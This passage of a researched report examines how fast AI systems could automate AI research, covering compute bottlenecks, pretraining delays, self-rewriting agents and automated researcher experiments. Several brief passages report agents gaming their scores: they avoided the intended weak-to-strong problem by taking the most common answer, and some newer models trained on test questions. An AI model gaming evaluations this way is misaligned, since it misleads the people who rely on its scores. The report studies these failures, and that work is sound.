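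The gain looks less impressive beside other results. The agent used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic had already reported a score of 49 per cent on the full SWE-bench Verified set with a scaffold its engineers wrote. The Darwin Gödel Machine had therefore largely caught up with human engineers from a poor starting point. In the month the paper appeared, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 72.7 per cent with a simple scaffold, more than the older model had scored after 80 rounds of changes to the code around it.

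*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which people wrote the procedure that decides what to change. The newer system combines that procedure and the task-solving agent in a single program, all of which it can edit. It added features such as a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance, some of which also helped with other kinds of tasks. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it rewrites code but doesn't change the model's weights.

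*What Improves, Who Drives It* points out that rising scores alone don't show strong self-improvement. In a survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They find no evidence yet of improvement that reliably accelerates.

An agent that rewrites its scaffold may also build tools that its model can't use well. Developers can train a model to use tools, but *What Improves, Who Drives It* notes that this doesn't show the model can adapt to tools that change after its training. If it can't, it will need more post-training before the agent can benefit from its best new tools.

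### Learning during use

Developers could also remove part of the delay by letting a model's weights change while people use it. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) tried a temporary version of this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. Their system worked on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. For every puzzle, it made extra practice examples by rotating and otherwise altering the ones provided. It trained briefly on these before answering, which made it up to six times as accurate as a comparable model without this training. It discarded the weight changes after each puzzle, so nothing it learned from one could help with the next.

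In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them, keeping the resulting changes to its weights. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for notes that later helped it answer questions without the passage. Its accuracy reached 47.0 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent when it trained on the passage itself. After a series of such updates, however, it began to forget earlier passages. Such forgetting is the main technical problem in continual learning, which aims to let a model keep acquiring knowledge without losing what it already has.

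The leading laboratories are working on models that keep learning after training. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild," as Axios reported in *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). He also warned that the real world is much messier than the board games that earlier DeepMind systems taught themselves to play.

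If continual learning worked well, a model that discovered something during a research project could remember it without waiting for the next training run. A company would still have to combine what millions of copies had learned and check each new set of weights before relying on it. Changing the model's design would take as long as before, because trying new architectures would still require separate training runs. Continual learning would therefore mostly help models gain knowledge and skills faster.

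### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: to improve security for the weights and to better align the model's aims and behaviour with what its developers intend. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

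The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, added the delay to its model of how AI might automate AI research. In the model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's researchers and AI systems can keep looking for better algorithms while the run is delayed, and the run can use what they find. Larsen and colleagues describe the same effect in their analysis of perplexity limits. If a company holds back its training runs but not its research, unused discoveries pile up, and it can catch up quickly once it starts training again.

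A six-week delay to a training run can set a company's research back by only a few days, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and the planned run takes 91 days. After six weeks, algorithms are about 24 per cent more efficient, so the run can reach the same level in 74 days. The model arrives 25 days late instead of 42, and the company continues its research with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would have made research 10 per cent faster, the company loses about two and a half days of progress.

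These inputs are illustrative and don't come from the AI Futures Project. If the new model would have made research twice as fast, the same delay would set research back 25 days. A pretraining delay has little effect only while each new model is just modestly more useful for research than the last, and the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026 suggests that some improvements may be larger.

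Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. According to Lifland, a 14-day wait would do more than the six-week pause if the company applied it to every new model:

| Measure | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
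| 14-day wait before research use, every model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait before research use, every model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |

A waiting period lengthens every round, while the six-week pause lengthens only one. The wait starts when training ends, so better algorithms can't make up for it by shortening the training run. Its effect is still limited, because researchers would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and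 a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

All of these figures come from one model of AI progress, so they aren't independent evidence. That model also assumes that research can continue almost as well without the newest pretrained system, and will therefore always find that a short pretraining delay matters little.

### Testing whether training sets the pace

Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is a weak test of whether pretraining limits how quickly its AI systems get better at research. Continued improvement between November and January would suggest that it doesn't, but six weeks is short compared with the usual gap between models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) also pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, so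 a slowdown could come from either the pause or the loss of those researchers.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much training runs and other slow processes delay AI progress. One useful figure would be the time between the first successful small-scale test of an improvement and its use in the systems that do the company's research. A company could report this separately for scaffolds, post-training and pretraining, along with how much each contributed to those systems' research ability. If most of the contribution came from changes that went from test to use in days, a three-month training run would not be what limits the speed of progress.

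For a more direct test, a company could take its existing pretrained models from each year from 2023 to 2026, give them the same modern post-training and scaffold, and compare their performance on AI research tasks that take days or weeks. If the 2023 model came close to the 2026 one, new pretraining would have added little, and shorter loops could produce most of an acceleration. If it fell far behind, much of the progress would require better pretraining. The company could then repeat the test with several generations of post-training on each model. If the older models stopped improving after a few generations while the newer ones continued, that would show how long the shorter loops can keep working before they need another pretraining run.

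## Whether computing power for experiments limits automated research

The final training run is only a small part of what a new model costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, 9.6 per cent of that went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid mostly for experiments, but also for generating training data and for models that OpenAI never released.

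The equation used to estimate *r* leaves out computing power for experiments because its only input is labour. Millions of AI researchers could propose far more ideas than today's staff, but without more chips, a company could test only about as many at full scale as it does now.

The 90 per cent figure is rough. Epoch AI started from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run by assuming that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably lower than their share of the spending.

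Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of the research computing budget at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are excluded. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research computing budget grew to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models that year, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion, but Epoch AI's breakdown doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

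Heavy spending on experiments indicates how much a small change in staff or computing power would matter, but it doesn't prove that experiments limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget sensibly, 1 per cent more of any input raises research effort by about that input's share of the spending. If staff take a third of the budget and computing power takes the rest, 1 per cent more staff adds about a third of a per cent. This rule can't be applied to a hundredfold increase, because the shares would change along the way.

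OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 per cent, but the total barely changed because researchers used more on other models, evidently for work that had been waiting.

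### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Drivers and cars are complements for a taxi company, since a thousand drivers are little use with ten cars. In AI research, more labour could replace some experiments by improving how experiments are designed and selected. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, labour and computing power are complements.

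Economists often describe the possibilities with this formula:

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*Y* is research effort, *L* is labour and *K* is computing power for experiments. The number ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Suppose *L* and *K* both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1, and automation then multiplies labour by 100 while the chips stay the same. If ρ is 0.5:

*Y* = (½ × 10 + ½ × 1)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

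If ρ is −1:

*Y* = 1 ÷ (½ × 0.01 + ½ × 1) = 1 ÷ 0.505 ≈ 1.98

The same hundredfold increase in labour therefore raises research effort either 30-fold or less than twofold. The table also gives the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the number researchers usually estimate. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

| ρ | σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
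|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | None |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |

When ρ is negative, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, but the limit can be high. With a ρ of −0.25, a hundredfold increase in labour could immediately make research about five times as fast, assuming its speed is proportional to effort. Further labour would add less and less, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find. A shortage of computing power can therefore prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still allow several years' worth of progress in a single year.

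Estimates of how much AI would have to raise staff productivity to double overall research progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that the increase would have to be about ten times what AI had already achieved among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of about 40-fold and argues that about fivefold would be enough. In the formula with equal weights, a fivefold increase in labour doubles research effort if ρ is about −0.35, and a 40-fold increase does so if ρ is about −0.96. The ceilings would then be about 7 and 2, respectively. Different weights would change these values, but the two estimates are far enough apart that automation would transform research under one and only modestly speed it up under the other.

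### Evidence from company budgets

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from how AI companies have combined staff and chips. They show that if labour and computing power are substitutes, fully automated research accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. If they are complements, explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

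Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. They then fitted this equation:

ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ × ln(*w*/*p*)

Here *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computing power. Computing power got much cheaper relative to staff over the decade. σ is above 1 if companies used more than 1 per cent more computing power per employee for each 1 per cent fall in its relative price. The estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. With equal weights in the formula, a hundredfold increase in labour would then raise research effort about 35-fold.

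But as the leading models get larger, a fixed amount of computing power allows fewer realistic tests. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as they would if extra staff could not replace experiments. This time Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

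The contrast survived most changes to the data:

| Data | σ, using computing power | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, and its margin of error extends above 1. The case for substitutes is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

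Neither version is clearly right. The data on computing power are better than those on experiments, but if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. The version with experiments has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. OpenAI's larger research budget and smaller final run in 2025 suggest that the ratio can change a lot within a year.

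Whitfill and Wu treat their findings with caution because their data cover only four companies, the wages are partly estimated, and the staff numbers include people outside research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The most helpful evidence would show whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

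Some algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same error. Most individual changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the tested improvements made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as one of the older design, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

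Gundlach and colleagues then compared the two designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models, can process all the tokens of a training text at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

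A better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold, and the remaining improvements 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, all the gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that came from the two changes whose benefits depend on scale. The total is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million weights and is sensitive to how the LSTM's trend continues. It also leaves out better data, reinforcement learning and everything after 2023.

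This finding could mean that past estimates of *r* are too high, because the efficiency they rely on can appear to grow even without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that trains the same improved transformer every year with more computing power. The transformer's efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at exactly twice that of an ordinary transformer.

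If the number of chips stopped growing, the part of measured efficiency progress that depends on larger training runs would stop too. If that part made up a third of past efficiency growth, on a logarithmic scale, Tadepalli's *r* would fall from 1.07 to 0.71, and Ho and Whitfill's *r* for language models would fall from 1.89 to 1.26. If it made up just under half, even the higher figure would fall below 1. The true share is unknown. It isn't simply the 88 per cent, because the transformer was also a large improvement at small scale.

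Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training computing power. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 1 to 10 increases capability from 10 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. An automated workforce could therefore find much better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before capability increased.

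They also suggest a reason to doubt that this would happen. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If they had been short of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as university researchers do now. AI systems with a fixed stock of chips could look for such methods from the start. This is plausible, but the past record can't show how much they would find.

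### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers don't have to test every idea at full size, which is the most important reply to the worry about computing power. If they could predict the result of a large run from one a thousand times smaller, the same chips could run a thousand tests instead of one. But if their predictions stopped improving, the thousandfold gain would happen only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain doesn't change the condition for an explosion. To change it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

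Small experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020 a team that included Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, published rules for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. The rules worked well at the sizes the team had tested but recommended too little data for larger models, partly because the tests were small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following those rules would have wasted almost three-quarters of the computing power for a typical notable model of 2023. An algorithm could even make small models worse and large ones better, and a company that tested it only on small models would then reject it.

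Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments are more encouraging. Their models were tiny, but comparing several sizes still showed the transformer's advantage growing with size. A company could test each idea at a few small sizes and look for gains that increase, instead of relying on a single result. This would use far less computing power than a full-size test, although errors grow the further the trend is extended. Gundlach and colleagues also knew from history which design would win, and a company testing new ideas would not.

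More efficient training reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it doesn't necessarily allow more experiments relative to the final run. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed for training does so for both the experiments and the final run. If a company uses the freed computing power to train a more capable model, it will need correspondingly larger tests. It can run more experiments for each model only if it also limits the final run. Chan and colleagues add that research could shift towards methods that need less computing power, or towards improvements that need no experiments. For example, an AI system might prove that a calculation can be done in fewer steps.

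Better decisions about experiments would also save computing power. AI systems could spot a faulty experiment before it starts, stop a hopeless run early or avoid repeating a test that another team has already done. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But if one experiment in ten is currently useful, perfect selection could make the same chips at most ten times as productive. Like better predictions from small runs, better selection could greatly speed up research without making it keep accelerating.

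### When AI pays for more chips

All of these arguments assume a fixed stock of chips. In practice, better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this slower loop in their analysis, using a general theory that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek published in 2026. Whether progress accelerates depends on the combined strength of three effects:

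- AI systems find better algorithms, which make later AI systems more capable.
- More capable systems earn money for training computing power and data, which raise capability directly.
- The same money pays for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speed up the search for better algorithms.

Progress accelerates if the three effects add up to more than 1. For example, if they were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, better algorithms alone would not be enough, but the total of 1.1 would be. This would not be self-sustaining acceleration as defined earlier, because it requires more computing power, but it could still produce a runaway if the chips arrived quickly enough.

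In the formula with ρ at −1, a hundredfold increase in labour raised research effort less than twofold. If the company also had four times as many chips, research effort would rise to 7.7 times its original level. If near-frontier experiments are the limit, the extra chips help only if the company uses them to run more experiments. If it also makes its final runs four times as large, it can run no more full-size experiments than before.

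AI companies have been adding chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue has also grown quickly, but Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still covers much of the companies' spending. The loop therefore depends partly on investors' expectations, which could change faster than AI's abilities.

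The companies' computing power can't grow faster than the world's supply for long. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of all AI computing power, so they can expand for a few years by taking a larger share. If they now use 40 per cent, and their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, they would need all of it in about two years. After that, their growth would depend on how quickly manufacturers could make chips and builders could finish data centres.

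AI could speed up those stages too. It already helps engineers design chips, and robots might eventually do more of the work in factories. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek find that an explosion is possible in principle, even if some tasks resist automation, when AI takes over both software and hardware research fast enough. But new designs take years to reach data centres, and some planned data centres are never built. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Energy and the size of the economy could also limit expansion. More chips can therefore loosen the limit on research over several years, but probably not within the few months that the fastest scenarios require.

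### What companies would have to publish

AI companies hold nearly all the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish their yearly spending on researchers, computing power for experiments, and running AI systems that do research. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run would show how much progress depends on scale. Companies could also report how large an experiment they need before they trust a new method, and how often the result holds in the final model. If the experiment size they need has grown in proportion to the largest models, the version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis that uses experiments is closer to the truth.

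The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would make this cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. The answers would be guesses, but from the people who decide which experiments to run.

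A company can use the same chips to run experiments or AI researchers, so how it divides them would also help show whether AI labour can replace experiments. As AI labour gets cheaper, a company should spend a growing share of its budget on it if labour can replace experiments, and a shrinking share if it can't. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That fits the idea that labour can replace experiments, but the starting share may have been tiny, and any company would expand its use of agents when they first became useful. The trend will be more informative once agents do most of the coding and their price is still falling.

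## Whether models can make the research breakthroughs themselves

If today's learning method has a limit, more researchers, shorter training runs and more chips would all help less. Progress would then stall until somebody found a new approach, as the third view predicts. The limit would matter much less if an AI system could find the new approach itself. AI systems now carry out whole research projects and beat human researchers at some of them, but nobody has published a case of one making an advance as important as the transformer.

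### Breakthroughs and tuning

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the clearest example of a breakthrough. Earlier language models had to store any information that might be useful later in a text, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with computing power.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which produced the reasoning models of 2024, is a more recent example. Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up by fitting several curves to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

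Neither advance was entirely new. Researchers had worked on reinforcement learning for decades, and earlier models already used a form of the transformer's central mechanism. The two advances count as breakthroughs because they changed a part of the method that most other work took for granted and made many further improvements possible. Tuning, by contrast, makes the existing method work better, for example through cleaner data, faster code or better settings.

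Tuning can still add up to large gains, so runaway self-improvement might not need a breakthrough. It would need one if gains from the present method levelled off before AI systems became good enough to keep research accelerating.

### AI systems that speed up their own training

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. An engineer gives it a working program and a way to score the results. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the program, software runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes.

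One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a small piece of code that chips run over and over) that multiplied large matrices during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the multiplication, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, according to the announcement quoted in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026).

Gemini models had therefore helped to speed up Gemini's training, but the training method stayed the same. Code that is 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so a total saving of 1 per cent means that the kernel had used only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that any improvement to it could have saved.

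OpenAI reported a similar kind of gain in July 2026. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead so a large model can check them together. The resulting improvements raised the efficiency of text generation by more than 15 per cent, but people had invented the technique years earlier.

### Automated researchers

Agents have also developed their own training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model judged which of two chatbot answers was better and made many mistakes. The agents had to use these judgements to train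 a model about eight times as large.

The score was the share of the performance gap that the training recovered. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model would reach 80 per cent if it trained on correct answers. If it reaches 75 per cent with only the weak teacher's help, the score is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

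The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Some of their successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method, which scored 0.75, trained the strong model only on examples whose labels fitted the way it already grouped similar texts. Wen and colleagues call this idea "alien", but most of the others were simple and intuitive.

The comparison with human researchers was uneven because they only tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring, and they sometimes avoided the intended problem. On a set of mathematics questions, they found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher.

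The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another good one failed on code. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's production training system to try a method that had earlier scored 0.78, this time on Claude Sonnet 4. It gained half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted it poorly. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the data and models used to develop them. This is a serious weakness in a search for breakthroughs, which have to work in the largest models.

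In a later experiment, agents found methods that transferred better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent wrote a training method and used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability. The agents could not train the small model to copy a stronger one.

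The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers.

Those humans were among 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method won on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average.

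Chen, Wen and Kirchner also compared 30 runs that started from the human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. For these problems, the agents didn't need people to tell them where to start, although people had chosen the problems and the tests.

In a smaller trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. A company could therefore already have one model do part of a leading model's post-training, at least where good tests exist.

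An AI system can also take a project from an idea to a publication. Chan and colleagues describe an early demonstration that Chris Lu and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026. The system came up with its own ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the conference itself, and a paper can pass review without influencing how companies train their models.

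### Agents that won't change course

In all these experiments, people had picked a suitable problem and built a reliable way to score it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) left more of the work to the agent. Each agent got a small pretrained model, a target test, one chip and ten hours. It had to find training data, choose a method and write the code from scratch. The benchmark used four of these models and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice.

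In March 2026 the best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 per cent. The pretrained models scored 7.5 per cent without further training, or 18.1 per cent with a few examples in the prompt. The versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1 per cent. The agents did better on narrow targets. One trained a Google model to score 89 per cent on the use of software tools, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version, which had to be good at many other things too.

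Agents have since improved quickly. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, includes new results for one of the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version averaged 36.5 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for the pretrained model and 44.8 per cent for the developer's version. This closed 79 per cent of the gap, while the best agent in March had closed 36 per cent across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol's version scored higher than the developer's on the use of tools, by 93.5 to 84 per cent, but much lower on creative writing, by 13.6 to 49.2 per cent. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes how other teams have raised scores by giving agents better ways to plan, organise data and record results.

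Even an agent that matched the developers' scores would not have made a breakthrough, because the developers used known methods. The benchmark is more informative about what agents do when a method stops working. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,338 attempts at the benchmark. It counted a change of strategy whenever an agent switched to a different training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages, but not when the agent changed only settings, data format or code.

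Agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 moves between training runs, or 2.1 per cent. Which strategy they tried first depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually began by training all the model's weights on worked examples, while OpenAI's Codex usually began by training only a small set of weights.

This habit limits what more effort can achieve. Suppose the best possible strategy would score 90, the agent's first strategy could score at most 70, and the agent reaches 65. Better settings and fewer bugs can recover 5 of the missing 25 points, but the other 20 require a different strategy.

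Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what the agents lacked, using Claude Opus 4.6 on three of the tests. They gave it a journal of past experiments, a library of training skills and a second agent that reviewed its results. With these, it closed 75.1 per cent of the gap, up from 48.6 per cent. But it adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions for improving the current strategy and none of the 21 for changing it. On one test, it wrote a reinforcement learning program, as the reviewer had suggested, but never ran it. More computing power for reasoning raised the agent's scores on the two easier tests but didn't lead it to change strategy either. On the hardest test, about 14 million extra tokens produced only one more correct answer.

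The agent could carry out a better strategy when people gave it one. When they stopped it partway through and told it to use a particular new strategy, it did better on all three tests than when it had continued on its own, by as much as 17.4 points. When they only asked it to reconsider, it kept its strategy every time.

The mid-run comparison used only one attempt per test, and the researchers chose the new strategy. Newer models might also behave differently. Lim and colleagues tried several, including Claude Fable 5, but stayed with Opus 4.6 because the newer models gave more variable results or trained on the test questions.

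### Research judgement

Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, includes choosing which questions deserve months of work, recognising a promising idea before there is much evidence for it, and knowing when to abandon an approach.

The evidence on AI systems' research ideas is mixed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Si and colleagues found in 2025 that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones, while Trehan and Chopra found in 2026 that AI systems had weaknesses in both taste and execution. High ratings alone don't show good judgement, because an idea can be rated highly and still fail.

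Models have become better at smaller decisions. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions during AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. These decisions were about the next step in a project, where earlier results are available and feedback comes soon. Choosing between whole proposals may be harder to learn because the outcome takes months to appear and depends on many other things.

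Models also struggle to find out why an experiment has gone wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues found that in tests, earlier models usually beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but solved few complex debugging problems. Someone optimising gets a score after every attempt, while someone debugging may see no sign of progress until they find the bug. Debugging matters for breakthroughs because a good new method can fail at first for a trivial reason, and a researcher who can't find that reason may abandon the method.

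### What mathematical proofs show

The strongest evidence that AI systems can have important new ideas comes from mathematics. In 2026 Claude Fable and the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another. METR also records that OpenAI's Astra answered half of one problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, and that GPT-5.4 Pro, working with Liam Price, settled another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

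These results show that language models can do more than repeat or slightly rearrange what people have written. Solving such problems takes both long chains of reasoning and ideas that generations of mathematicians had missed. A system that can do this might also be able to invent a better way to train models.

But checking a mathematical proof is cheaper than testing an idea in AI research. Suppose one idea in a thousand works. If each check costs $10, finding the good idea costs about $10,000. If each check takes a $100,000 training run, finding it costs about $100 million.

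A proof checker also gives a definite answer, while a training experiment can give a misleading one. Suppose again that one idea in a thousand works, and that good ideas always pass an experiment but 5 per cent of bad ones also pass by chance. Of a thousand ideas, about 51 will pass, and only one of them will be good. Repeating the experiment removes most of the bad ideas that passed by chance. It doesn't remove ideas that work in small models but fail in large ones, because they will pass every small test.

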